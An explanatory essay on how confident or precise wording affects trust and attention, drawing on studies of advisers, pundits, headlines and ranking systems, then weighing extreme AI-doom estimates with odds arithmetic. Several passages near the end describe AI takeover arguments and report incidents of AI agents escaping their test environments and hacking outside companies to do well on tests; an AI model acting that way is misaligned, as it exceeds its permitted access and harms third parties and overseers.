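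The effect depends on whether the listener thinks the speaker could know the answer so exactly. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) note that fine detail stops influencing people once they doubt the speaker's expertise, trustworthiness or willingness to cooperate. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments showing that an exact number can give a different impression of the speaker in different situations.

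Most well-known p(doom) figures are round, such as 10%, 20% or 50%, so this research probably explains little of the attention they get. An answer of 11.3% might even reduce trust, because most listeners would wonder how anyone could know the decimal. But even a round percentage is more exact than "a serious risk", and that difference may matter more than the one between round and precise percentages.

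### Doubt about the outcome and doubt about oneself

An adviser can express doubt about an event ("Brazil has a 70% chance of winning") or about their own judgment ("I'm not sure, but I think Brazil will win"). In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished between these kinds of doubt in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a game, and made their own forecasts. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, and in two they chose between advisers.

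As in earlier research, participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they didn't dislike advisers who gave a range, stated a numerical probability or said that one result was more likely than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, most preferred the one whose advice included some uncertainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

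This complicates the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone's students preferred the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, whereas participants here had no general preference for a flat prediction over a probability. One difference between the designs is that Price and Stone's advisers both gave probabilities, so students were choosing between two uncertain forecasts. Bagchi and Ince similarly found that people trust a forecaster more when she gives an event a higher likelihood. People may prefer an 80% forecast to a 65% one without wanting a forecast of 100%.

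Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested confidence intervals, ranges that a forecaster expects to contain the true answer. By giving an interval, an adviser acknowledges that the central number could be wrong. Participants could keep their own forecast or adopt the adviser's. In all but one of the studies that made this comparison, they were more likely to adopt the adviser's forecast if it came with an interval, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

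The 2018 studies found one exception. Participants didn't like it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably", even though the word expresses about as much doubt as "a 70% chance". This may be because giving a number suggests the adviser has thought about how large the doubt is, while "probably" could be a way of avoiding blame.

Research on public statistics has produced similar results. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments, including a preregistered replication, on whether people trust a figure and its source less after learning that the figure is uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary*, when the uncertainty was given numerically, people became appropriately less confident in the figure but didn't lose trust in its source. The small loss of trust in sources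 came mostly from verbal statements of uncertainty.

The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* quotes Van der Bles's warning that journalists often report highly uncertain estimates "as absolutes", and that people may feel misled when they find out. The experiments concerned facts that somebody could in principle count, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

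In a talk, Rude (2023) compared studies whose results favour overconfidence with those whose results favour ranges, and asked whether the kind of uncertainty could explain the difference. People distinguish between chance, as with a die that hasn't been rolled, and missing knowledge, as with a rolled die hidden under a cup. Listeners who think a football match is partly luck may accept an expert's probability as the best anyone can do, but the same probability may sound like ignorance if they think a competent expert should know the answer.

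Listeners could see AI doom as either unpredictable or knowable. One who thinks that the future depends on unpredictable political choices may find an estimate of 10% reasonable, while one who thinks that engineers ought to know whether their own product is safe may not.

### When confident advice turns out to be wrong

Confidence can reduce a speaker's credibility if listeners discover a mistake. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reported two experiments on testimony. In the second, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Participants at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident witness more credible, the British Psychological Society reports.

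Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, but only one had been sure about it. Participants seem to have asked whether each witness's confidence was a good guide to accuracy, a rough check of calibration. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults make this check and five- and six-year-olds don't, although the children do take confidence and accuracy into account separately.

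The witness experiments simply told participants about the mistakes. Sah and colleagues wanted to know what happens when mistakes are harder to discover. Their participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, then heard from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser named a ten-pound range and a level of confidence, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for unconfident ones. Participants could then revise their guesses, and more accurate guesses improved their chances of winning $100. The researchers measured persuasion with this ratio:

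persuasion = |final guess − first guess| / |adviser's estimate − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 from the adviser and settles on 165 scores 15/20, or 0.75.

In the first study, 184 people estimated weights from ten photographs and learned the real weight for only the first five. They followed advisers who had been accurate on those five much further (0.84) than advisers who had been inaccurate (0.54), and the adviser's confidence made no clear difference. Afterwards, they rated confident advisers as more credible than less confident ones if the advisers had been accurate (4.00 against 3.67), but less credible if they had been inaccurate (2.23 against 2.84).

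The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could find out whether the adviser had been right. Some received this feedback free, some received none, and others could buy it with one of the lottery tickets they earned for accuracy. The table gives the average persuasion scores.

| Feedback on accuracy | Participants | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
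| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For sale | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The gap in the first row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Based on the no-feedback averages, a person whose first guess was 20 pounds from the adviser's estimate would move almost 19 pounds towards a confident adviser and 12 pounds towards an unconfident one. Whether the adviser was right made no difference, since participants couldn't tell. Participants' credibility ratings differed much less (3.54 for confident advisers and 3.20 for unconfident ones), which suggests that confidence influenced people more than they acknowledged.

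When feedback was for sale, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. People were therefore less likely to check the confident advisers, who influenced them more. Declining may have been reasonable, because feedback cost a ticket, which was half the most anyone could earn on a photograph. It also arrived after the final guess, so it could help only with later photographs.

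Sah's advisers stated their confidence in writing, but people also convey it through posture and tone of voice. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) examined whether listeners punish overconfidence equally in both forms. Participants chose between a confident candidate and a cautious one as their partner for a task, usually guessing emotions from photographs of faces. They then learned that both candidates had performed equally on a practice round (below average in most experiments, and average in the one with students), and chose again.

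| Participants | How the candidates showed confidence or caution | Chose the confident one before | Chose the confident one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 444 online, male candidates | written statement | 68% | 40% |
| | posture and voice on video | 69% | 67% |
| 311 online, female candidates | written statement | 69% | 38% |
| | posture and voice on video | 71% | 66% |
| 256 students | written statement | 60% | 37% |
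| | posture and voice in person | 66% | 65% |
| 536 online | gestures during the practice round | 83% | 47% |
| | gestures during an unrelated task | 77% | 63% |

Confidence helped every candidate at first. Once the result was known, a written boast hurt the candidate, but a confident manner usually didn't. In the first experiment, the written boast initially gave the confident candidate an advantage of 0.90 standard deviations in how much people wanted to work with him, but after the result was known he had a disadvantage of 0.29. When the candidate showed confidence through posture and voice, the advantage fell from 0.75 to 0.28.

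Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A candidate who wrote that he had done better than most people was plainly wrong, while one who leaned back in his chair and spoke loudly hadn't claimed anything about the task. In another experiment, with 462 people, both candidates denied that they had been confident. Participants found the denial more believable from the man who had only acted confident than from the one who had expressed his confidence in writing (3.63 against 2.33 on a six-point scale).

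The last two rows of the table show a test of this explanation using identical videos. Participants watched a man nod as he tapped answers on a tablet. When they believed he was doing the practice round, his gestures counted against him after he did badly, and his lead disappeared. When they believed he was rating products online, he kept much of his lead. People can hold a confident manner against someone, but they need to know what the person was confident about.

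### Applying the results to p(doom)

These experiments were about topics such as stock prices, sports results and strangers' weights. Participants had little to lose, and in some cases they saw an adviser for less than half a minute. Many were American students or people who take online surveys for money. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) reports an international experiment with a wider group of 10,519 people, but it was about statistics during the COVID-19 pandemic. Sah and colleagues caution that the effects of confidence may vary between cultures. Someone who hears a p(doom) may also already have a firm opinion about AI companies, so applying these findings to p(doom) is an inference.

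If Gaertig and Simmons' results apply to P(doom), speakers can use a percentage to admit doubt about the future and lose little or no credibility. Someone who says "I'm not sure, maybe 10%" would probably lose more credibility than someone who says "I think it's about 10%", although both might believe the same thing.

Editing can have a similar effect. The *Newsnight* clip of Geoffrey Hinton left out his warning about how little anyone knows, which may have made him more persuasive and less accurate.

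The same research suggests that speakers could give a range without losing their audience. Someone who believes the risk is between 5% and 30% has no obvious need to say 10% just to sound competent. Listeners also learn more from the range than from a single number and a disclaimer.

People who state a p(doom) are much less likely to be penalised for overconfidence. Today's listeners can't yet check an estimate of extinction by 2036, so they are in the same position as Sah's no-feedback group, where confident advisers had the most influence. Even in 2036, survival would discredit only people who had been nearly certain of extinction by then, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to penalise those who had confidently put the risk at zero.

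Listeners can still check what else a speaker has predicted, such as what AI systems would be able to do by a given year. This takes time, and Sah's participants were least inclined to check the advisers who sounded surest. An interviewer could make checking easier by asking for a prediction about the next 12 months along with the p(doom). A confident mistake about those 12 months could damage trust in the p(doom), even though the two predictions concern different things. In the car accident experiment, the witnesses were wrong only about what they had been doing earlier in the day, but this changed whom people believed about the crash.

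## Evidence from pundits, headlines and social media posts

It is fairly easy to find out whether confident people get more attention on television and social media, but much harder to tell whether their confidence is the reason. Speakers there decide for themselves how sure to sound, and the ones who sound sure may also be funnier, angrier or better known. Experiments reduce this problem because the researcher decides which adviser sounds sure.

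### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of public experts is Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The project took almost two decades, according to a Long Now Foundation summary of one of his talks (2007). To score political forecasts, Tetlock recruited 284 experts and asked them about their own specialties and about subjects they knew little about. For each question, they rated the likelihood of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, and he waited to see which occurred.

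Begley, in *Why pundits get things wrong*, counts 82,361 predictions, but the Long Now Foundation counts 28,000 forecasts. Both counts are probably about right, since 28,000 questions with three ratings each would make 84,000 predictions.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared the experts with a strategy that needs no knowledge, giving every outcome a probability of one third. According to Collins, the experts barely beat it, although they did better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates. A doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made almost no difference to accuracy.

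The experts' style of thinking did affect their accuracy. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" know one big thing and try to explain everything with it, while "foxes" know many small things and combine them. Most people fall between the extremes, but experts closer to the fox end tended to make better forecasts.

Begley reports that the more the media celebrated a pundit, the less accurate the pundit was. Marquette University Law School describes fame as the only consistent predictor of accuracy, with more famous experts doing worse. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes the book as saying that "experts in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked "far from the limelight".

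Tetlock's evidence is observational, so it doesn't establish the cause. Producers may prefer guests who sound sure, but experts may also become surer after years of being asked for short answers on air. He seems to favour the first explanation. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that the media encourage forecasting and that experts who want a lot of attention shouldn't be diffident. He also recalled that the best political forecasters had given Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident had given her 95% or 98%. One election isn't enough to judge who was better calibrated, but the most overconfident forecasters' Brier scores for this one were nearly twice as bad.

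The economist Bryan Caplan objected in a 2005 Econlib post that Tetlock had deliberately left out questions that experts would find "dumb". An expert who gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong will look useless if asked only the hard ones. This is a good objection to the claim that experts predict little better than chance, but it doesn't explain why famous experts did worse than obscure ones, since neither group was asked the easy questions.

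Hedgehogs can also seem to be better forecasters than they are. Tetlock said in WNYC Studios' *The guessing game* that they would be overrepresented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, even though their "batting averages" were worse. Suppose 100 hedgehogs each make a different bold prediction that has a 5% chance of coming true, while 100 foxes say each of these events is unlikely. About five hedgehogs will be right, and people will remember them as prophets. The foxes gave better probabilities, but people are less likely to remember someone for calling an event unlikely. For the same reason, one famous early prediction about AI is weak evidence that the person's p(doom) is well calibrated, and a long record of ordinary predictions would be stronger evidence.

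### Baseball on Twitter

Editors and producers helped decide which of Tetlock's experts became famous, and their choices may reflect what they thought audiences wanted. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, looked at Twitter, where readers choose whom to follow. They studied sport because a game ends with a winner. A stock picker, or someone who gives a p(doom) without a deadline, can always say that people haven't waited long enough.

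Starting a week before the 2012 baseball playoffs, Smith and Wooten collected more than a billion tweets that mentioned a team or its city. Their software searched these for phrases that predicted a result and found 1.6 million predictions. They judged confidence by the strength of the wording, so "the Bears will destroy the Dogs" counted as confident and "the Bears will beat the Dogs" did not. Among people who claimed sports expertise, they classified those with Twitter-verified accounts as professionals and the rest as amateurs.

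Among professionals, always sounding confident was associated with almost 17% more followers, and always being right with only 3.5% more. Among amateurs, the figures were almost 20% and 7%. Smith and Wooten adjusted for account age, how often the user tweeted and how much they engaged with other users.

Smith and Wooten concluded that pundits are confident because the public demands it. The amateurs support this to some extent, since no television network had told them to sound bold. But Smith and Wooten only observed the accounts, and the predictions came from a few weeks, while the followings had built up over years. Popularity may therefore have made some people bolder. Some readers may also have followed the accounts for entertainment, since "destroy" is livelier than "beat" and predicts a one-sided game as well as a winner.

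Readers may care about accuracy even though it earns only a small reward, because it can be hard to check. ESPN's account made 27 of the predictions in the sample and got 41% of them right, but few of its followers would have calculated that rate. Sah's participants also relied most on the confident adviser when they couldn't check the advice.

### Certain and uncertain wording

Confident language seems to attract attention even when nobody is making a prediction. In *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021) found that brands' Facebook and Twitter messages got more likes, comments and shares when they contained words such as "always", "everything" and "forever". The study covered more than 15,000 messages, according to Pezzuti in Advertising Week's *Expressing Certainty in Social Media Messages Engages Consumers*.

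That part of the research was observational, but Pezzuti and colleagues also ran two controlled experiments that varied the wording. Certainty made a brand seem more powerful, and people engaged more with brands that seemed powerful. The effect was stronger among people who are comfortable with large differences in power. This may not carry over to forecasts, because a brand that promises to be there "forever" isn't giving a probability, and few readers would want a safety researcher to seem powerful in the way a brand does.

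Science news is a closer comparison, because the writer is reporting something that could be wrong. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (2024), Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues used a language model to score how uncertain more than 2 million tweets about research findings sounded. Many people had posted several of these tweets, so the team could compare the same person's uncertain and confident tweets. This removes much of the problem with the baseball study, because the person's fame is the same in both cases.

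Among tweets by the same person, one that sounded one standard deviation less certain got about 4% fewer retweets. People whose tweets were on average one standard deviation less certain got about 10% fewer. Both figures allow for follower numbers, emotional language and other factors. The 4% is larger than the effect of moral and emotional words in the same data (1.6%), but much smaller than the effect of follower numbers. Follower numbers were skewed in this group, so a one standard deviation increase meant about 720,000 more followers, and it went with 66% more retweets. Even if the 4% applied to posts about AI, it couldn't explain why one warning gets 100 million views and a similar one gets almost none.

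To test whether the wording itself mattered, Stavrova and colleagues had ChatGPT write a certain and an uncertain version of ten of the tweets. They showed 292 people one version of each tweet, chosen at random. People were slightly less willing to share the uncertain versions (by 0.22 standard deviations) and trusted them less (by 0.39). They also expected other people to find the uncertain versions less useful and less interesting.

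This is good evidence that wording can affect what people say they would share, though the two versions differed in more than certainty. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic "significantly enhances" the absorption of amino acids or "suggests" that it "might potentially enhance" it. The first version also implies a larger benefit, and the second uses three hedges, which makes it tiresome to read. Without a plainly worded version for comparison, it is unclear whether certainty attracted people or the repeated hedging put them off.

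Comments on news sites show a similar pattern to the tweets, again as an observed association. Stavrova and colleagues report that in *Expressions of doubt in online news discussions* (Evans et al., 2021), comments on *New York Times* articles got fewer recommendations from readers if they contained more uncertain language.

### When doubt helps

Stavrova and colleagues also review evidence that points the other way. Consumers thought restaurant reviews were more reliable when the reviewers expressed some doubt and weren't too enthusiastic. Members of the US House of Representatives had higher public approval when they expressed uncertainty in floor debates. Scientists who communicate uncertainty can seem less competent, but also more honest and trustworthy.

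The studies may conflict partly because they measure different things. Approval of a politician and trust in a reviewer are opinions about a person, while a retweet is a quick action, often meant to amuse or alarm friends. In experiments on misinformation, a headline's truth affected how accurate people thought it was, but not whether they would share it. A careful speaker could therefore keep people's trust but reach fewer of them.

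That can't be the whole explanation, because participants in Stavrova's own experiment also trusted the uncertain messages less. How the doubt is expressed probably matters too. The ChatGPT versions relied on hedging words, which did more harm than numerical ranges in earlier experiments, and Stavrova's team didn't test ranges.

### Negative headlines

A p(doom) could also attract attention because it is about death, whether or not the speaker sounds sure. The strongest field evidence on bad news comes from Upworthy, a website known for clickbait. Its editors wrote several headlines for a story, showed them to different visitors at random and counted the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) draws on a dataset of 22,743 of these tests, run between 2013 and 2015, and analyses the 12,448 that met its criteria.

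Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are proportional changes to a small number. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one negative word would raise it to about

1.39% × 1.023 ≈ 1.42%

or roughly 32 more clicks for every 100,000 times the headline appeared.

Upworthy assigned visitors to headlines at random, so differences between the visitors don't explain the result. But it varied whole headlines rather than single words, and the researchers counted the negative words afterwards. For one story about a girl and some cartoons, a headline that included "it still crushed me" got a click rate of 1.10%, while one that included "incredibly troubling" got 0.66%. The two headlines also differed in length, in how personal they were and in how much of the story they gave away. Robertson's team adjusted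 for length and complexity, and the pattern held up under several other checks, but they couldn't adjust for everything an editor might change.

Headlines with more fearful words got fewer clicks, which is evidence against the idea that fear sells. Headlines with more sad words got more clicks, as the researchers had predicted, and anger made no clear difference. A headline such as "AI could kill all humans" is both negative and frightening, so we can't tell from these results whether it would get more clicks or fewer. Robertson and colleagues point out that people click in private but share in public, and that fear may matter more for sharing.

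*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) covers 43,932 headlines and also examines words about group identity. It uses the same Upworthy archive as the earlier study, so it is a useful extension but not an independent confirmation.

Neither team measured certainty, but Engaging News Project's *Clickbait headlines* offers a small clue. It compared ordinary headlines with headlines phrased as questions. People liked the questions less and expected less of the stories. Editors can use a question to express doubt, as the *Los Angeles Times* did when it asked if there was really a 10% chance that AI could kill us all. But readers may dislike question headlines because they seem like a trick, and disliking a headline doesn't always stop people from clicking.

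### How ranking could favour confident posts

On most large platforms, software also influences what people see. It predicts how likely each user is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest predictions near the top. In 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose a simplified system predicts only reposts and replies and counts a repost as worth twice as much as a reply. A post's score is then

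score = 2 × (chance of a repost, in %) + (chance of a reply, in %)

The table shows three invented posts about the same AI forecast.

| Post | Repost | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 2% | 1% | 5 |
| Hedged | 1.5% | 1% | 4 |
| Hedged and asking readers what they think | 1.5% | 2.5% | 5.5 |

If people have reposted confident claims more often than hedged ones, a social media platform's ranking system learns to predict the same for new posts. It then ranks confident posts above hedged ones, so more people see and repost the confident ones. Writers notice which of their posts did well and write more like that. This can happen even if the system doesn't measure confidence and nobody at the company intends it.

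The last row shows that posts expressing doubt can also spread this way. A writer who admits to being unsure may get replies from people who think they know the answer, and a system that counts replies will rank the post higher. Whether confident or doubtful posts spread further depends on how people react and how much weight the company gives each kind of reaction.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, examined which tweets Twitter's ranking system favoured. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the ranking system would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated the tweets without being told which set they came from.

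The tweets chosen by the ranking system expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and hostility to political opponents (by 0.24 each). Among political tweets, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Participants liked the system's choices slightly more overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. A post can therefore rank highly even if it isn't what people say they want to see.

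Milli and colleagues did not include certainty among the 26 outcomes they tested. Angry partisans often sound sure of themselves, so the system may have promoted confident tweets as a side effect, but that is a guess. The audit also took place when the platform was still called Twitter, more than three years before Jacob Coxon's post about AI.

Ranking also complicates Stavrova's field study. A tweet's retweet count depends on how readers reacted to it and on how many people the system showed it to. Some of the 4% could come from the ranking rather than from readers' own preference, and the counts don't separate the two.

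### The missing test on AI forecasts

Confident wording is associated with more attention in sport, advertising and science news, but researchers have seldom varied the wording deliberately, and none of these studies used forecasts about AI. The closest study, *Affective, Cognitive, and Contextual Cues in Reddit Posts on Artificial Intelligence* (Savela, Pellert and colleagues, 2024), examined emotional and reasoning language in 455,634 Reddit posts about AI. It wasn't about predictions, and the posts date from 2005 to 2018, before p(doom) became a common interview question.

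A direct test would be simple to design. A newspaper could write four headlines for one article about a researcher's estimate of extinction by 2036, and show each to a random group of readers. Two headlines would give a probability of 10% and two would give 90%. In each pair, one researcher would sound sure of the estimate and the other would admit doubts. To avoid misleading anyone, the newspaper would need real researchers who held those views, or an openly hypothetical article. Comparing the groups would show whether readers respond to the size of the number, to how sure the researcher sounds or to both, which none of the field studies can show.

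The test would have to be large. Suppose the usual click rate is 1.39%, as at Upworthy, and confidence raises it by 4%, to borrow the size of Stavrova's retweet effect. A standard rule of thumb for the number of readers needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two headlines is

16 × 0.0139 × 0.9861 / 0.000556² ≈ 710,000

for each headline. A big news site could manage that in a few days, but a psychologist with a few hundred volunteers would probably find nothing, even if the effect was real.

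## Near-certain doom and near-zero dismissal in public debate

Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 99.9% or more, and Yann LeCun puts it below 0.01%. Both are computer scientists with long experience of AI. If they mean the same event, at least one of them has badly misjudged its probability.

### Why some people expect doom

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its title expresses a conditional estimate in words. According to International Business Times, they argue that nothing stops AI from improving once it reaches human level, and that the goals developers train into a system may not survive once it can rewrite itself. They also argue that because developers grow neural networks instead of designing them, developers can't inspect a system's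 plans.

Soares thinks AI could wipe out humanity without hating people. He told CNN, in a report that Scripps News republished, that escaped AI systems might have some goal that more computers would help them achieve. If they also had no reason to keep the planet habitable for humans, he said, the "default outcome" would be a world that people can't survive in. He called the death of everyone the most likely outcome.

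"Most likely" could mean 55%. bb.lv's *Свыше 95% что человечество вымрет из-за ИИ* (2026), an article on a Latvian news site that cites *The Times*, gives Soares's estimate as at least 95%. It also quotes him comparing the world to a car speeding towards a cliff, and saying that he doesn't claim nobody can stop the car. If his 95% assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, and he thought there was an even chance of preventing that, his overall p(doom) would be only 47.5%. (The same article attributes Lex Fridman's 10% to Sundar Pichai.)

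Lists of p(doom) estimates put Yudkowsky above 95%, but the book's claim doesn't commit him to any overall figure. Someone could agree with the whole book and still have a low p(doom) if they expect governments to ban superintelligence in time.

Yampolskiy, who works at the University of Louisville, said on Fridman's podcast in June 2024 that there is a 99.9% chance AI will destroy humankind within 100 years. Tangermann reports his reasoning in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind*. Yampolskiy argues that users have made every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. In his view, developers can get closer to perfect safety by spending more but will never reach it, and a system that makes a billion decisions a second for a century will eventually cause a problem.

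The arithmetic partly supports Yampolskiy. Such a system would make about 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, so even if only one in 10¹⁸ went wrong, we would expect about three mistakes. But software makes mistakes every day without causing human extinction, so he also has to show that at least one of these mistakes would kill everyone and be impossible to correct.

His long deadline makes the number less strange than it looks. Suppose the risk of extinction were 6.7% every year. Over a century it would come to

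1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999

If Evan Hubinger's 10% risk per decade continued for ten decades, the total risk would be 65%. Much of the gap between the two men's estimates could therefore come from the different periods they cover, though the 65% figure depends on people never getting better at preventing the disaster.

Yampolskiy has also put the chance as high as 99.999999%, in an online post. His deadline has since become shorter, at least in titles written by other people. The newsletter seemorerocks, in *AI Scientist*, reposted a July 2026 podcast whose title gives the 99.9% figure for catastrophe "by 2030". With a yearly risk of 6.7%, the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 27%.

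### Why others expect almost no risk

Of the three deep learning pioneers who shared the Turing Award, only LeCun isn't deeply worried. The lists put his estimate under 0.01%, with a note that doom from AI is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. In October 2026 he said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI ending humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). The "zero concerns" in the headline referred to the recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked outside companies.

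LeCun called those incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their developers had designed the test environments badly. Soares could agree with all of that. He fears a system that pursues its task regardless of what it damages, and an agent that hacks another company to do well on a test is a small example. But LeCun expects engineers to fix such faults as they appear, while Soares expects a system so capable that its first serious fault would leave no chance to correct it.

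The French site Developpez.com gives more of LeCun's reasons in *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. He thinks that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution that machines would lack, that engineers will build guardrails into AI systems, and that today's language models don't understand the world. The first reason is a good answer to fears of a power-hungry robot, but Soares's argument doesn't rely on such an urge. The third is a reason to expect the danger later, so by itself it can't support a tiny probability of catastrophe at any time in the future.

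The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further and doubts that "superintelligence" is a sensible idea, because he thinks intelligence is a collection of skills, not one quantity that can keep rising. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, however one defines the word. He cites a joke paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans, since size has many dimensions too. Alexander has the stronger argument, but a person can accept that AI will become far smarter than humans and still doubt that it will kill them.

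Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the idea of an AI catastrophe. The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz's AI Crusader* describes a June 2023 conversation in which he told a colleague, "AI is not going to murder every person on the planet!" That month he published a 7,000-word essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

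Marc Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in a passage quoted in AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023). A category error is a mistake like asking how much the number seven weighs. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and that it has no reason to want anybody dead because it never had to fight for survival as animals did. On the website of his firm, a16z, he makes the case for AI by arguing that intelligence improves almost everything people do, from medicine to raising children.

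If Andreessen is right that the idea makes no sense, 0% is the natural estimate. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still works steadily towards checkmate. He also assumes that people will stay in control, which Yudkowsky and Soares dispute. And a person could use an AI to make a weapon even if no AI ever "decides" anything.

Andreessen doesn't seem to have changed his mind. He was still describing AI as code in August 2025, in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*. In June 2026 he appeared on a podcast from the think tank CSIS. According to the episode description, he now advises the US president on science and technology. He sees regulation, policy and infrastructure as the biggest barriers to progress, according to his firm's summary of the episode, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*.

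Some scientists doubt extinction for the more practical reason that killing everyone would be difficult. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, told CNN that a virus doesn't assemble itself any more than Lego bricks do when someone throws them on the floor. If a plot has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole plot has only a 3% chance. Soares replies that the particular plot doesn't matter, since a superintelligence would find one that people haven't imagined. If it had twenty independent plots, each with a 3% chance, there would be a 46% chance that at least one succeeded. But the plots wouldn't be independent, because one precaution, such as keeping AI out of biological laboratories, could stop several. Neither argument easily supports an estimate as extreme as 0.01% or 99.9%.

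### How much evidence an extreme number needs

Percentages make extreme estimates look closer together than they are. The step from 99% to 99.9999% looks tiny, but it cuts the chance of survival from one in a hundred to one in a million. Odds show the difference better. They compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% estimate is odds of 1 to 9. To update on new evidence, one multiplies:

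new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if doom is coming / chance of seeing it if doom isn't coming)

Evidence doubles the odds of doom if it is twice as likely when doom is coming as when it isn't, and halves them if it is half as likely. The table starts from even odds.

| P(doom) | Odds of doom | Steps from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | no number is enough |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | about 13 halvings |
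| 10% | 1 to 9 | about 3 halvings |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | about 4 doublings |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | about 10 doublings |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 to 1 | about 20 doublings |
| 99.999999% | about 100 million to 1 | about 27 doublings |

A person who starts from even odds and ends at 99.9999% needs evidence that favours doom by about a million to one, which is about twenty doublings of the odds. Each doubling requires independent evidence, so twenty essays that repeat one argument aren't enough. From the same starting point, LeCun would need evidence of about ten thousand to one against doom, which is more than the thousand to one in favour that Yampolskiy needs for his 99.9%.

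Both sides can reply that nobody should start from even odds. Andreessen compares fear of AI to superstition, and people have wrongly predicted the end of the world for thousands of years. Someone who starts at odds of 1 to 9,999 for that reason already agrees with LeCun, and would have to double those odds about 23 times to reach Yampolskiy's 99.9%. Soares would start at the other end. If he is right that doom is the default unless people do something special, then survival is the outcome that needs evidence.

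Even odds aren't a neutral starting point. Someone who gives extinction, disempowerment and a good outcome equal chances starts with a 67% chance of doom in the broad sense, which includes both extinction and disempowerment. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, called the argument over the burden of proof "null hypothesis football". Yampolskiy and LeCun have seen much the same evidence, so most of the difference between their estimates probably comes from their starting points.

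This also helps explain why news rarely seems to move either of them. Suppose the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face was twice as likely in a world headed for doom. Someone at 10% should move to about 18%. Someone at 0.01% should move only to 0.02%, and someone at 99.9% to 99.95%. LeCun and Yampolskiy could both update perfectly and sound exactly as they did before. (LeCun would probably say that careless engineering made the hack equally likely in either world, in which case nobody should move.)

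Extreme estimates can be reasonable. Someone can be 99.9999% sure that a lottery ticket will lose because they know how many tickets there are. Yampolskiy and LeCun have nothing similar to count, so they depend on their arguments, which can contain mistakes. If Yampolskiy allowed a 1% chance that his argument was wrong, and a 50% chance of survival in that case, his p(doom) couldn't be higher than 99.5%. If LeCun allowed a 1% chance that his was wrong, and a 10% chance of doom in that case, his p(doom) would be at least 0.1%, ten times the figure on the lists. To defend their numbers, both have to be almost certain that they haven't overlooked anything, and that certainty is seldom justified when reasoning about unprecedented technology.

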